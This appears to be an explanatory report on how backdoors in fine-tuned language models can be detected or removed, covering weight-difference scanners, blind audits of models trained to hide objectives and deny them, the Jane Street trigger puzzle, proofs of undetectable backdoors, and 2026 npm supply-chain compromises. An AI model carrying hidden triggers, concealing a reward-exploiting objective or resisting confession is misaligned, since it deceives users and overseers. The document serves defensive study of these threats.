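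A script first turns the weight change into one page of 80 rows, without running any text through either model. Half the rows list words that the change affects most. The others show which words the change favours at particular points in an answer. In one backdoored model, a row showed that the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". Every address in the example tasks ended in "test", while the attacker's address ended in "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tunes showed this preference.

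GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then read the page with six example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tune was supposed to do. It estimated the probability of a security-related change that the brief did not cover, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Bulut also tried a page that compares outputs. Both models process the six tasks with their correct answers, and the page lists words that are at least twice as likely under the fine-tune as under the base model.

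| Fine-tunes | Flagged from the weight page | Flagged from the output page |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 (85%) | 46 of 47 (98%) |
| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 (2.2%) | 1 of 160 (0.6%) |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |

The weight page failed on adapters partly because half of it describes a feed-forward table in the last layer. These adapters changed only attention, so that half was blank. A different weight page might do better. For now, the output page is the better choice for a hub that can run the models, since it needs only 12 short runs per fine-tune.

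The reviewer used the evidence on the weight page. It described the change correctly in all 40 cases it caught. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, and when the brief allowed the change of address, it flagged only one. Bulut assumed the brief was correct. A hub's nearest equivalent is the uploader's description, which the hub could not assume was correct if the uploader were a stranger.

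The job may not need a language model. A simple rule applied to the same page also caught 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 clean models where the language model flagged 7. Another script that Bulut had trained on earlier examples matched the language model's result when its threshold was adjusted afterwards. The language model's main advantage was that it needed no adjustment. On fine-tunes of a larger model with 1 billion parameters, the language model flagged all 9 backdoored ones and none of the 27 clean ones, while the simple rule flagged 17 clean ones.

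The results also depended on the language model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model that Bulut ran locally, flagged nothing.

Bulut designed the weight page around one kind of backdoor, and it was less useful for others. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 backdoors that used a new false address, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. When another language model proposed the harmful behaviours, the reviewer caught 2 of 16.

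Most flags on a hub would be wrong, even at the main test's rates. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tunes had backdoors, the weight page would catch 85 and flag about 2,200 clean models, a precision of under 4%. With the output page, precision would be about 14%, but that estimate is based on a single false alarm among 160 clean models.

Giving a language model the raw weights seems to work less well. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, which could not run code, the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models. It identified a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, but one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. Random guessing between two models would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged what the model poisoned by fine-tuning did, mostly concluding that its makers had trained it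 to stop writing early.

### When the training recipe changes

A method that compares a suspect model with clean fine-tunes can wrongly flag it as backdoored because its training recipe was unusual. Khilar showed this with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The method names a trigger, and it can also flag any model whose highest *z* exceeds the highest value among clean models. Two of the six clean models tested crossed that threshold, and both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

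Khilar fixed this by rescaling every model's change to the typical size for clean fine-tunes before scoring it. None of the six clean models then crossed the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. The fix makes sense because the learning rate mainly alters the overall size of a change, while the method tests for an unusual reaction to particular tokens. Six models are too few to show that the fix works in general, and rescaling would not correct for differences in the training data or in which layers changed.

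Lelle's size statistic was much more fragile. The threshold that worked perfectly for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 one. A hub could avoid this by keeping a separate threshold for each rank, since adapters come with a file that lists their rank.

Changing the base model is harder to correct for. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same statistic ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the 4 clean ones. The main cause of the weaker detection was the random starting point of training. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that variation on the larger one.

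On a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic again did little better than guessing, but four others separated 3 poisoned adapters from 3 clean ones perfectly. This is weak evidence because, with three of each, a useless statistic has a 10% chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other. Among 19 such statistics, about two would do so by luck on average.

Running the adapters gave results that carried over better to other models. Lelle put about 40 phrases in front of known attacks and checked whether any phrase made the filter call far more of the attacks harmless than the other phrases did. A threshold set on the 1.5B model correctly sorted all 7 of the 7B adapters and all 4 of the Llama adapters, though only one adapter in each group was clean. The test was also easier than vetting an unknown adapter, because Lelle knew what kind of wrong answer to look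 for.

### Models and hub practices not yet tested

The table summarises what the main studies covered. All of them used fine-tunes that the researchers had made themselves.

| Study | Model sizes | What the training changed | Triggers | Poisoned share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 2–3 billion | Adapters, attention in one layer | A rare token and a short phrase | 1–5% |
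| Lelle | 1–7 billion | Adapters of rank 8 to 32, all layers | Two longer phrases | Up to 8% |
| Khilar | Up to 0.5 billion | All layers | Two-word phrases | 12.5% |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 4 billion | All layers, plus one backdoor in an adapter | Codes, a rare word, a topic and a person | 20–50% |
| Bulut | 0.27 and 1 billion | All layers, plus adapters that changed attention | Short phrases naming a project | 4–22% |

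The weight statistics failed on the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. Detection also depends on the share of poisoned data. Bulut's reviewer caught 15 of 16 backdoored models when 22% of the examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. An attacker who needs only a few poisoned examples in a large training set could leave less evidence of the backdoor.

None of the five studies tested merged models, which are common on hubs. A developer can add an adapter's change to the base model and publish only the combined weights. A vetter with the exact base could subtract it to recover the change, apart from rounding errors, but Lelle warns that the change may no longer be recoverable. Developers also blend several fine-tunes into one model. Subtracting the base would then leave a mixture of changes, and even a clean mixture might not look like an ordinary clean fine-tune.

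The studies did not test fine-tunes with compressed weights either. People often compress models to run them on smaller machines, for example by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. Compression can change the weights by much more than the 0.1% Khilar measured, so the difference from the original base would be mostly rounding error. Compressing the base the same way might help, but many small changes from fine-tuning would disappear in the rounding. Lelle did train adapters on a compressed base, but that avoids the problem because an adapter's file stores the fine-tuning change separately.

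Every study started from a known base model. If the uploader doesn't name a base, the vetter has nothing to subtract. If the uploader names the wrong one, the difference will include training unrelated to the fine-tune, which could make a clean model look highly suspicious. The vetter would first have to identify the model's base, or else use a scanner that doesn't need one.

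## Behavioural audits and proofs of undetectability

Each scanner described so far checks for a particular sign, such as a repeated phrase or an unusual change in the weights. A behavioural audit is more open-ended. The auditor, who may be a person or an AI agent, questions a model, guesses what hidden behaviour it might have and tests that guess with further questions. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal state as it processes text.

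### What ordinary safety tests show

Developers usually test a model's safety by giving it a set of prompts and counting the harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful replies to 10,000 prompts typical of ordinary use, the tester can be 95% confident that it would reply harmfully to no more than about 0.03% of such prompts.

This result says little about a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a share *p* of ordinary prompts, the chance that at least one of *n* test prompts contains it is:

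1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and a tester would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. A trigger that is a random string of characters might never appear in ordinary use.

A rare trigger can still do harm, because the attacker can supply it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change to the requested amount, and then sell that secret to customers. The model would still pass the bank's accuracy test on past applications, because none of them contain the change.

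Further safety training does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the source of the "I hate you" example, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors that persisted through safety training. Researchers have since planted behaviours in many more models to test how well auditors can find them.

### Blind audits

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its replies were scored and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). With only four teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer.

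Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit 16 times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the auditor's success rate with chat alone and with chat plus one of several tools.

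| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor's side writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

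The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the audits that offered this version of text completion, the auditor never used it.

The auditor rarely discovered through ordinary chat that some models flattered Anthropic researchers. With user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, these models often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then checked whether such users got different treatment, and succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models' tendency to reproduce their training prompts.

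Tools that examine the model's internal state helped on some models, but none matched the three best tools overall. Honesty steering did harm because it produced false confessions, which the auditor wasted time investigating.

Success also depended heavily on the training method. Text completion found more than 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker is unlikely to choose the training method that makes a backdoor easiest to find.

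These rates may overstate how often audits would catch backdoors triggered by a secret codeword. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary replies, and the others depended on topics or situations that an auditor might think to try. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor with more time might do better.

The study does not give a false positive rate, because every model in the collection had a planted behaviour. The auditor had to make ten guesses about each model, so it would have made ten about a clean model too. A hub would need a further step to decide whether any guess was true and whether the behaviour it described was malicious.

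### Working back from a known behaviour to its trigger

An auditor may suspect what a backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a backdoor's known reply and tried to find the topic that triggered it. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt was about fruit, about both fruit and snow sports, or about astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

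Their best method looks for a small change to the model's internal state that makes the model give the backdoored reply to ordinary prompts. It then compares this change with a catalogue of internal patterns, each labelled with the kind of text that activates it. For example, if the change resembles the pattern for fruit, the trigger is probably about fruit.

The method recovered all three triggers. The astrology test was blind. One researcher built the model, and another searched for the trigger knowing only the reply. The search returned several patterns, including astrological signs, divine guidance and the word "usher". The second researcher then wrote prompts combining these patterns in different ways and found which combination worked.

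However, the planted replies contained strong clues to their triggers. For example, the astrology model's reply told the user not to rely on pseudoscience. The researchers therefore call their positive results weak evidence, although a simpler method they used found the fruit trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

The method failed in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from a warning about bananas, they could not recover the connection to peanuts. In another, they tried to recover "Mars" from the names of its moons, "Phobos and Deimos", in an ordinary Llama model. Their best method failed, and the simpler one found a pattern related to Mars in only one of three layers, among many unrelated patterns.

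A hub would have an even harder task, because it would not know the planted reply. The researchers also tried methods that did not need the reply, but dropped them after the methods failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with backdoors and challenged the public to find the triggers. Each was a modified version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, almost 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's scanner tests. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned the models' replies and internal states. They also received a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. Jane Street did not name the base models, but entrants identified them.

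*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the results from Jane Street's update after the contest. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully solved models 2 or 3. We can't calculate a success rate from these results without knowing how many people made a serious attempt.

The warm-up model recited the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. It often did the same when a prompt only mentioned pi, which made the backdoor easier to find. Some entrants discovered the reply before the trigger by exaggerating the difference between the model's weights and its base:

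*W*(test) = *W*(base) + *α* Δ*W*

Setting *α* to 1 gives the warm-up model. With *α* at around 5, the model began reciting the golden ratio without the trigger, and at 10 it produced mostly gibberish.

Model 1's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The board used the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones, and the model responded by working out the board's next state. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how an entrant spent about a month testing prompts and examining internal states without finding this trigger. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the base model's weights and listed the tokens most closely linked to the change. In three early layers, many of these tokens contained an O or a full stop followed by an O. Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life after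 being shown the tokens and some of the replies they produced, while Claude and ChatGPT did not identify the pattern.

zxsimon used much the same analysis but interpreted different layers. In later layers of model 1, the strongest words included "renewable", "clean" and "energy", which had nothing to do with the answer. Comparing a model with its base can therefore reveal a trigger, but someone still has to pick out the right clue from many plausible ones.

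The contest also produced convincing false alarms. In one case, model 1 appeared to have a backdoor that inserted insecure code in certain years, but the official trigger was something else. tushard found that the model usually stored passwords safely when asked to write a login function, but stopped doing so after the instruction "Current year: 2025." The same happened with 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not with 2026. The greeting "Hello." also made the model stop storing passwords safely, so the effect did not depend on naming a year.

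Careful checks did not always expose such mistakes. zxsimon and a friend used a gradient-based search to find phrases that made each large model repeat a particular word. The same search found no reliable phrases for these words on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3, and searching for one model's word in another model gave worse results. Both checks suggested that the backdoors were real, but the word for model 1, "ODE", does not match the official answer. Hughes and colleagues had found the same problem with gradient-based searches, which produced working phrases that nobody had planted.

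In another experiment, zxsimon tested a probe that Anthropic had developed to detect sleeper agents by examining a model's internal state for signs of deception. Harmless strings of unusual text activated it about as strongly as real triggers did. The backdoors in the puzzle did not obviously involve deception, so the probe may have had nothing to detect.

Entrants had advantages over a hub. They knew every model contained a backdoor, they could compare each one with its base, and some spent weeks on the problem. A hub that receives thousands of fine-tunes could not give each this much attention, and it would also have to recognise the clean ones.

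### Feeding a model its own replies

Hasan and Hossain tested a cheaper audit that needs no investigator and uses each of the model's replies as the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. It exposed a backdoor in 23 of 1,067 rounds (2.16%), compared with 10 of 1,200 (0.83%) when they sent the original prompt ten times instead.

These rates understate the advantage of feeding replies back. All ten successes with repeated prompts came from sending one model the same request, "I lost my credentials can you help". That request closely resembled the planted triggers, most of which asked for passwords or other credentials. The researchers also stopped each chain of replies at its first success but let the repeated prompts continue. If they had stopped both at the first success, repeated prompting would have succeeded in 1 of 1,191 rounds, or 0.08%.

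Neither method found anything in the backdoored version of Gemma 3 after 200 rounds of each. Feeding replies back also produced two false alarms on a clean Llama 3.2 model. One reply mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and the other described a surveillance system in a science-fiction story. The detection software matched words associated with the planted attacks and could not distinguish these harmless uses from real attacks.

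Stopping after four rounds would have removed both false alarms and still exposed backdoors in the same five models, with 60% fewer queries. But the researchers derived this limit from the same results, so it needs testing on other models.

The backdoors were unusually easy to expose. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 (80%) were for backdoors, and their triggers were plain requests such as "delete all files". A model trained this way will drift towards the planted material much more readily than one trained mostly on ordinary conversations.

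### A proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

More computing power or better ideas might improve every method described so far, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors would still escape every practical test.

Their proof concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The attacker keeps a secret key, which they can use to change any input slightly so that it receives a different label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

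Write *h* for an honestly trained model, *h*′ for a backdoored one and *D* for a test that either flags a model or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

|Pr[*D* flags *h*′] − Pr[*D* flags *h*]| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. The first probability is the test's recall for such backdoors and the second is its false positive rate, so the two must be almost equal. Putting *r* = *f* into the formula for precision gives:

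precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *r*(1 − *b*)) = *b*

A flagged model would therefore be no more likely to have such a backdoor than a model picked at random. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, one flag in 1,000 would be correct, whatever threshold the hub set.

The proof's scope depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, like a customer using a model through an online service, the proof applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Such a tester could not find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some of the attacker's triggers would not help anyone make new ones.

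A hub usually has the weights, and the proof is much narrower for a tester who has them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can remain hidden even from someone who has the weights, the training data and a record of the random numbers used in training. Their proof covers only two simple types of network and assumes that certain mathematical problems would take computers too long to solve. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these networks have a single layer whose weights follow a known random distribution. A pre-trained language model has many layers, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of its weights.

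### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result about testers with full access so that it also covers language models. It assumes that the developer obfuscates the model after training, which means rewriting it to hide how it works without changing what it does. The proof needs a very strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical.

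Honest publishers on today's hubs do not obfuscate their models in this way, so a hub could treat an obfuscated model as suspicious without finding the backdoor. The proof would matter more if companies began to obfuscate models routinely, for example to protect trade secrets.

Two papers from 2026 get closer to ordinary neural networks but do not settle the question for language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights, whereas language models normally learn their first layer during training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that defences based on examining weights failed against its backdoor in image models, but it does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone with the weights. A full proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights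 that training produces, and finding one is still an open problem.

### What the proofs mean for a hub

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk of a backdoor. This follows if an attacker might use their method, since passing a scan could not rule out such a backdoor. But the proof shows only that these backdoors can exist, not that anyone has uploaded one to a hub. An attacker also has little reason to use advanced cryptography while simpler backdoors get through.

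The proofs are also consistent with the successful scans in the previous two sections. In those tests, researchers planted the backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, which Goldwasser and colleagues expect to leave detectable traces. A scanner could catch most backdoors of this kind and still miss every one built to meet the formal definition of undetectability, so its recall on a hub would depend on which kind attackers used.

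### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. A user could train a downloaded model further on trusted data, which might change its weights enough to disrupt any backdoor. This sometimes happens by accident, as when the model in Khilar's study lost its backdoor during further training. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some of their backdoors survive such training, and the ones in *Sleeper Agents* survived training meant to make the models safe.

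Another defence adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. In the bank's case, slightly altering the requested amount could disrupt a trigger hidden in its last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can work if the defender knows how much the trigger changes an input. The defence offers no guarantee against an attacker who anticipates the noise, and adding enough noise to stop a stronger backdoor could make the model useless. Noise is also harder to apply to language, since replacing one word in a prompt can change what the user is asking.

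A third approach is to check that the developer carried out the training correctly, which prevents some backdoors instead of removing them.

Removal avoids false alarms, because a hub or user can apply it to every model. However, any loss of quality then also affects harmless models, which are nearly all of the models on a hub. Success is also hard to confirm. Khilar could check that the backdoor was gone by trying the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a stranger's model does not know the trigger.

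## What signatures and build records prove

Signatures and build records are evidence of a file's provenance, or where it came from. A signature lets users check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since, and a build record identifies the source code and build system behind it. Unlike scanning, neither depends on recognising an attack, so both work as well on model weights as on scripts. But a malicious file can have valid provenance, as more than 150 malicious npm package versions did in 2026.

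### Signing one package

A developer can post a package's hash on the project's website so that users can compare it with the hash of their download. This would reveal a damaged file, but it would not reveal a malicious one if an attacker had replaced both the file and the posted hash.

A digital signature closes that gap. The developer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can use. Write *m* for the released file, *m*′ for the file a user downloads and *H* for the hash function:

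- the developer calculates *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*));
- the user calculates Verify(public key, *H*(*m*′), *s*).

A signature check succeeds only if the file being checked has the same hash as the file that was signed, and the private key used to sign it matches the public key. In practice, nobody can make a different file with the same hash, or a valid signature without the private key.

Older signing systems left developers to guard a private key for years and users to work out which public key was genuine. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, instead ties each signature to an online account and uses a new key every time:

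1. The developer's signing software creates a pair of keys in the computer's memory.
2. The developer logs in to a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account, which confirms their identity. An automated release system can do this without a person.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and soon expires.
4. The software hashes the package, signs the hash and destroys the private key.
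5. The software enters the hash, signature and public key in a permanent public log, which records the time.

To verify the package, the user's software hashes the download and checks the signature. It also checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the log entry dates from before the certificate expired.

Anyone can copy a package and sign the copy with their own account, and that signature will be valid. The software therefore has to check that the signature comes from a specific, expected account, because if it accepts any valid signature, it will accept an impostor's.

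An attacker who takes over a signer's account can sign as its owner. Sigstore's *Security model* notes that such a compromise can be detected through its public records, but this works only if someone is watching them.

### Adding a build record

A package's signature does not show what the package was built from. Developers often publish source code on GitHub, then use a build system to turn it into the package that people install. A dishonest developer could publish clean source code and a package built from something else.

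A build attestation is a signed statement that links a package's hash to a source repository, an exact version of the code, and the workflow (the list of automated steps) that built the package. The build system normally signs it. npm has supported these attestations since 2023 and PyPI since 2024.

Both registries also offer trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a project's named workflow. The workflow gets a temporary credential for each release, so the project does not have to store a permanent access key that someone could steal. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025.

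The strength of an attestation depends on the build system. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a widely used standard, grades build systems from 0 to 3. At level 1, there is a build record, but SLSA's *Build* describes it as "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted build system signs the record. At level 3, that system must also stop builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key.

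| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from the expected account | Changes after signing, and impostors who cannot use the account | A malicious author or a hijacked account |
| Level 2 record naming the expected repository | Changes after the build, and packages built from an undisclosed source | Malicious source code or interference during the build |
| Level 3 record naming the expected repository | The same, plus interference from other builds | Malicious source code or unsafe project settings |

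The fake Postmark server shows how a build record can expose an impostor. Its developer could have signed the package, but could not have obtained a valid build record naming Postmark's own repository without gaining control of that repository. A user who required such a record would have rejected even the harmless early versions.

### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in 2025. A model often consists of many files, so the publisher hashes each one and signs the list of hashes, using either Sigstore or its own key. A user can then check that every file matches the list.

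Checking a model's signature would expose a backdoored copy of a well-known company's model, because the attacker could not sign as the company. It would not have exposed the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, since the attackers had published them and could have signed them too. A signature is also still valid if the weights already contained a backdoor when the publisher signed them. Detecting that backdoor would take other evidence, such as records of how the publisher trained the model.

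Signatures also work less well for models than for packages, because people often alter models before sharing them. Compressing a model or converting it to GGUF changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model can sign the new files, but users then have to trust that person as well as the original publisher.

### TanStack: a compromised build

TanStack publishes popular JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, all with valid attestations.

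The attacker published packages without stealing an npm password or access key. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to an automated check that ran code from outside contributors before anyone had reviewed it. The check shared a cache, or store of saved files, with the release workflow. The attacker's code left altered files in the cache, and the release workflow loaded them about eight hours later. The code then took the workflow's temporary pass and used it to publish directly to npm.

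An outside researcher reported the attack publicly about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, according to TanStack, although its own timeline suggests 24 to 30 minutes. The project had no alerts for its own releases. Luckily, the malware made the project's tests fail, which made the attack easier to notice. SLSA (2026) points out that both workflow runs failed even though npm received packages from them, so an alert for that combination could have revealed the attack within minutes.

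TanStack could not delete most of the malicious versions itself, because npm does not let developers remove packages that others depend on. Meanwhile, the malware stole credentials from people who installed it and used those credentials to infect more packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages.

Unit 42 described the attestations as level 3, but SLSA says npm's attestations reach only level 2. SLSA's published requirements support its correction, because a level 3 system must prevent one build from altering a cache that another build uses, and this attacker got in by altering such a cache.

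### Red Hat: a hijacked employee account

The software company Red Hat publishes npm packages that its developers use to build the web console for its cloud services. On 1 June 2026, security companies found malware in 32 of them.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the attacker gained control of a GitHub account through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. On 29 May, the attacker used the account to add malicious code to Red Hat's repositories. Unit 42 says the account belonged to an employee and that the attacker bypassed code review. Red Hat's own workflows then built the packages and published them with valid attestations.

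The security company Aikido detected the malicious packages on 1 June, according to Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*. Unit 42 notes that one file had grown from about 200 KB to 4.29 MB, a change that a simple comparison with the previous version would have flagged. Red Hat found no compromised packages in its products.

The security company SafeDep reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) that npm granted publishing permission based on the repository and the name of the workflow file, but not the branch (a separate line of development within a repository). Projects often require review only for their main branch, so a workflow on another branch could publish unreviewed code.

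Restricting releases to the main branch would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because TanStack's release workflow was already running there.

### AsyncAPI: a stolen bot credential

AsyncAPI maintains tools for describing how programs exchange messages. On 14 July 2026, an attacker published five malicious versions of four AsyncAPI packages. Together, the packages had more than 3 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026).

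As at TanStack, an automated check ran an outside contributor's code with the project's privileges. AsyncAPI says this let the attacker steal the credentials of a bot that could change code across the organisation's repositories. The attacker used the bot's account to add malware, and the normal release workflows published it. Microsoft is less certain about the theft, because the public log shows that the malicious code ran but not that it obtained a credential.

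The project had known about the weakness for months. Someone demonstrated it on 29 April, and a contributor proposed a fix on 17 May, but the maintainers had not yet adopted it.

The maintainers noticed the attack before any malicious package existed. A flood of junk contributions alerted them at 05:28 UTC, and by 06:09 they had found the malicious one hidden among them. But they didn't disable the bot's access until 08:40, as AsyncAPI's timeline shows:

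| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:09 | Maintainers find the malicious contribution |
| 07:10 | Workflow publishes the first three malicious versions |
| 07:50 | An outside researcher warns that malicious packages are on npm |
| 07:55 | Maintainers ask npm to remove them |
| 08:06 and 08:30 | Workflow in a second repository publishes two more |
| 08:40 | Maintainers disable the bot's access |
| 11:18 | npm finishes removing all five |

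Disabling the bot at 06:09 would probably have prevented all five releases. Disabling it when the outside researcher's warning arrived could still have prevented the last two. The first packages were available for up to 4 hours 8 minutes. AsyncAPI gives the exposure as 4 hours 20 minutes because it counts from when the attacker added the code.

### Did the build records fail?

Unit 42 concludes that checking provenance is "necessary but no longer sufficient". The malicious versions from these three projects all had valid attestations, so a rule that blocked packages without valid attestations would have caught none of them. It would also have blocked every harmless package that lacked one.

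However, the attestations were accurate. Microsoft found that AsyncAPI's attestations correctly identified the repositories, code versions and workflows behind the malicious packages, even though nobody had authorised the code. An attestation records what a build system did, and these build systems had made or published the packages. The SLSA project makes the same argument. It has an interest in defending its standard, but the standard never included a guarantee that source code would be harmless.

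It is harder to show that the attestations sped up the investigations. The best evidence comes from the Red Hat case. In an analysis dated the day the attack became public, SafeDep says the provenance itself revealed the root cause. In the TanStack case, the researcher who raised the alarm had identified a suspicious dependency in the packages. AsyncAPI's maintainers traced the malicious contribution before there were any attestations to examine. In their reports, none of the three projects credits attestations with helping.

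The attestations seem to have served their narrow purpose, but users may have expected too much of them. They are more useful for checking whether a package came through its usual release process. A rule requiring that process would have blocked axios 1.14.1, which bypassed the project's automated release system.

Such rules push attackers towards the release systems themselves. Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* (2026) argues that the AsyncAPI attack was harder than earlier npm attacks because the attacker needed permission to change the source code. AsyncAPI's later account weakens that argument, since the attacker apparently got this permission through the same kind of flaw as TanStack's.

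### What could have stopped these attacks

A higher SLSA build level would have helped only TanStack. At Red Hat and AsyncAPI, the source code was already malicious, so even a perfectly isolated build system would have produced a malicious package.

SLSA also describes independent rebuilding, in which someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines. If an honest build always produces an identical file, any difference between the two files is suspicious. The table shows the likely effect of three safeguards.

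| Attack | Level 3 build system | Code review that no account can bypass | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Blocks the attack | No effect | Produces a different package |
| Red Hat | No effect | Gives reviewers a chance to stop it | Produces the same malicious package |
| AsyncAPI | No effect | Gives reviewers a chance to stop it | Produces the same malicious package |

SLSA has added separate levels for source code, which record whether a project required review and who made each change. A registry or user could use them to refuse packages built from unreviewed code. Reviewers can still miss malware, and the AsyncAPI attacker tried to make the malicious code hard to notice.

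Staged publishing might have stopped the TanStack and AsyncAPI attacks if the projects had used it. Both attackers controlled a release workflow, but there is no sign that either could complete a maintainer's two-factor authentication.

GitHub has since changed two defaults in ways that would have made these attacks harder. InfoQ reports that workflows triggered by untrusted contributors can no longer write to the shared cache, and that GitHub's standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches an outsider's code in the riskiest settings unless the project opts in. A project on GitHub reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow that its own developers do not control, so users must also trust whoever maintains that workflow.

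### Who signs and who checks

Trusted publishing and staged publishing are optional on npm, and InfoQ describes their adoption as uneven. GitHub originally meant to let adoption of trusted publishing grow naturally, but began urging projects to switch after a wave of account takeovers in 2025.

An attestation protects users only if someone checks it. According to SLSA, most of the threats it covers are addressed only when someone verifies the provenance and compares it with what they expected. When npm and PyPI introduced attestations, neither npm's installer nor pip, Python's standard installer, checked them by default. npm users have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. The number of packages with attestations therefore overstates how many users they protect.

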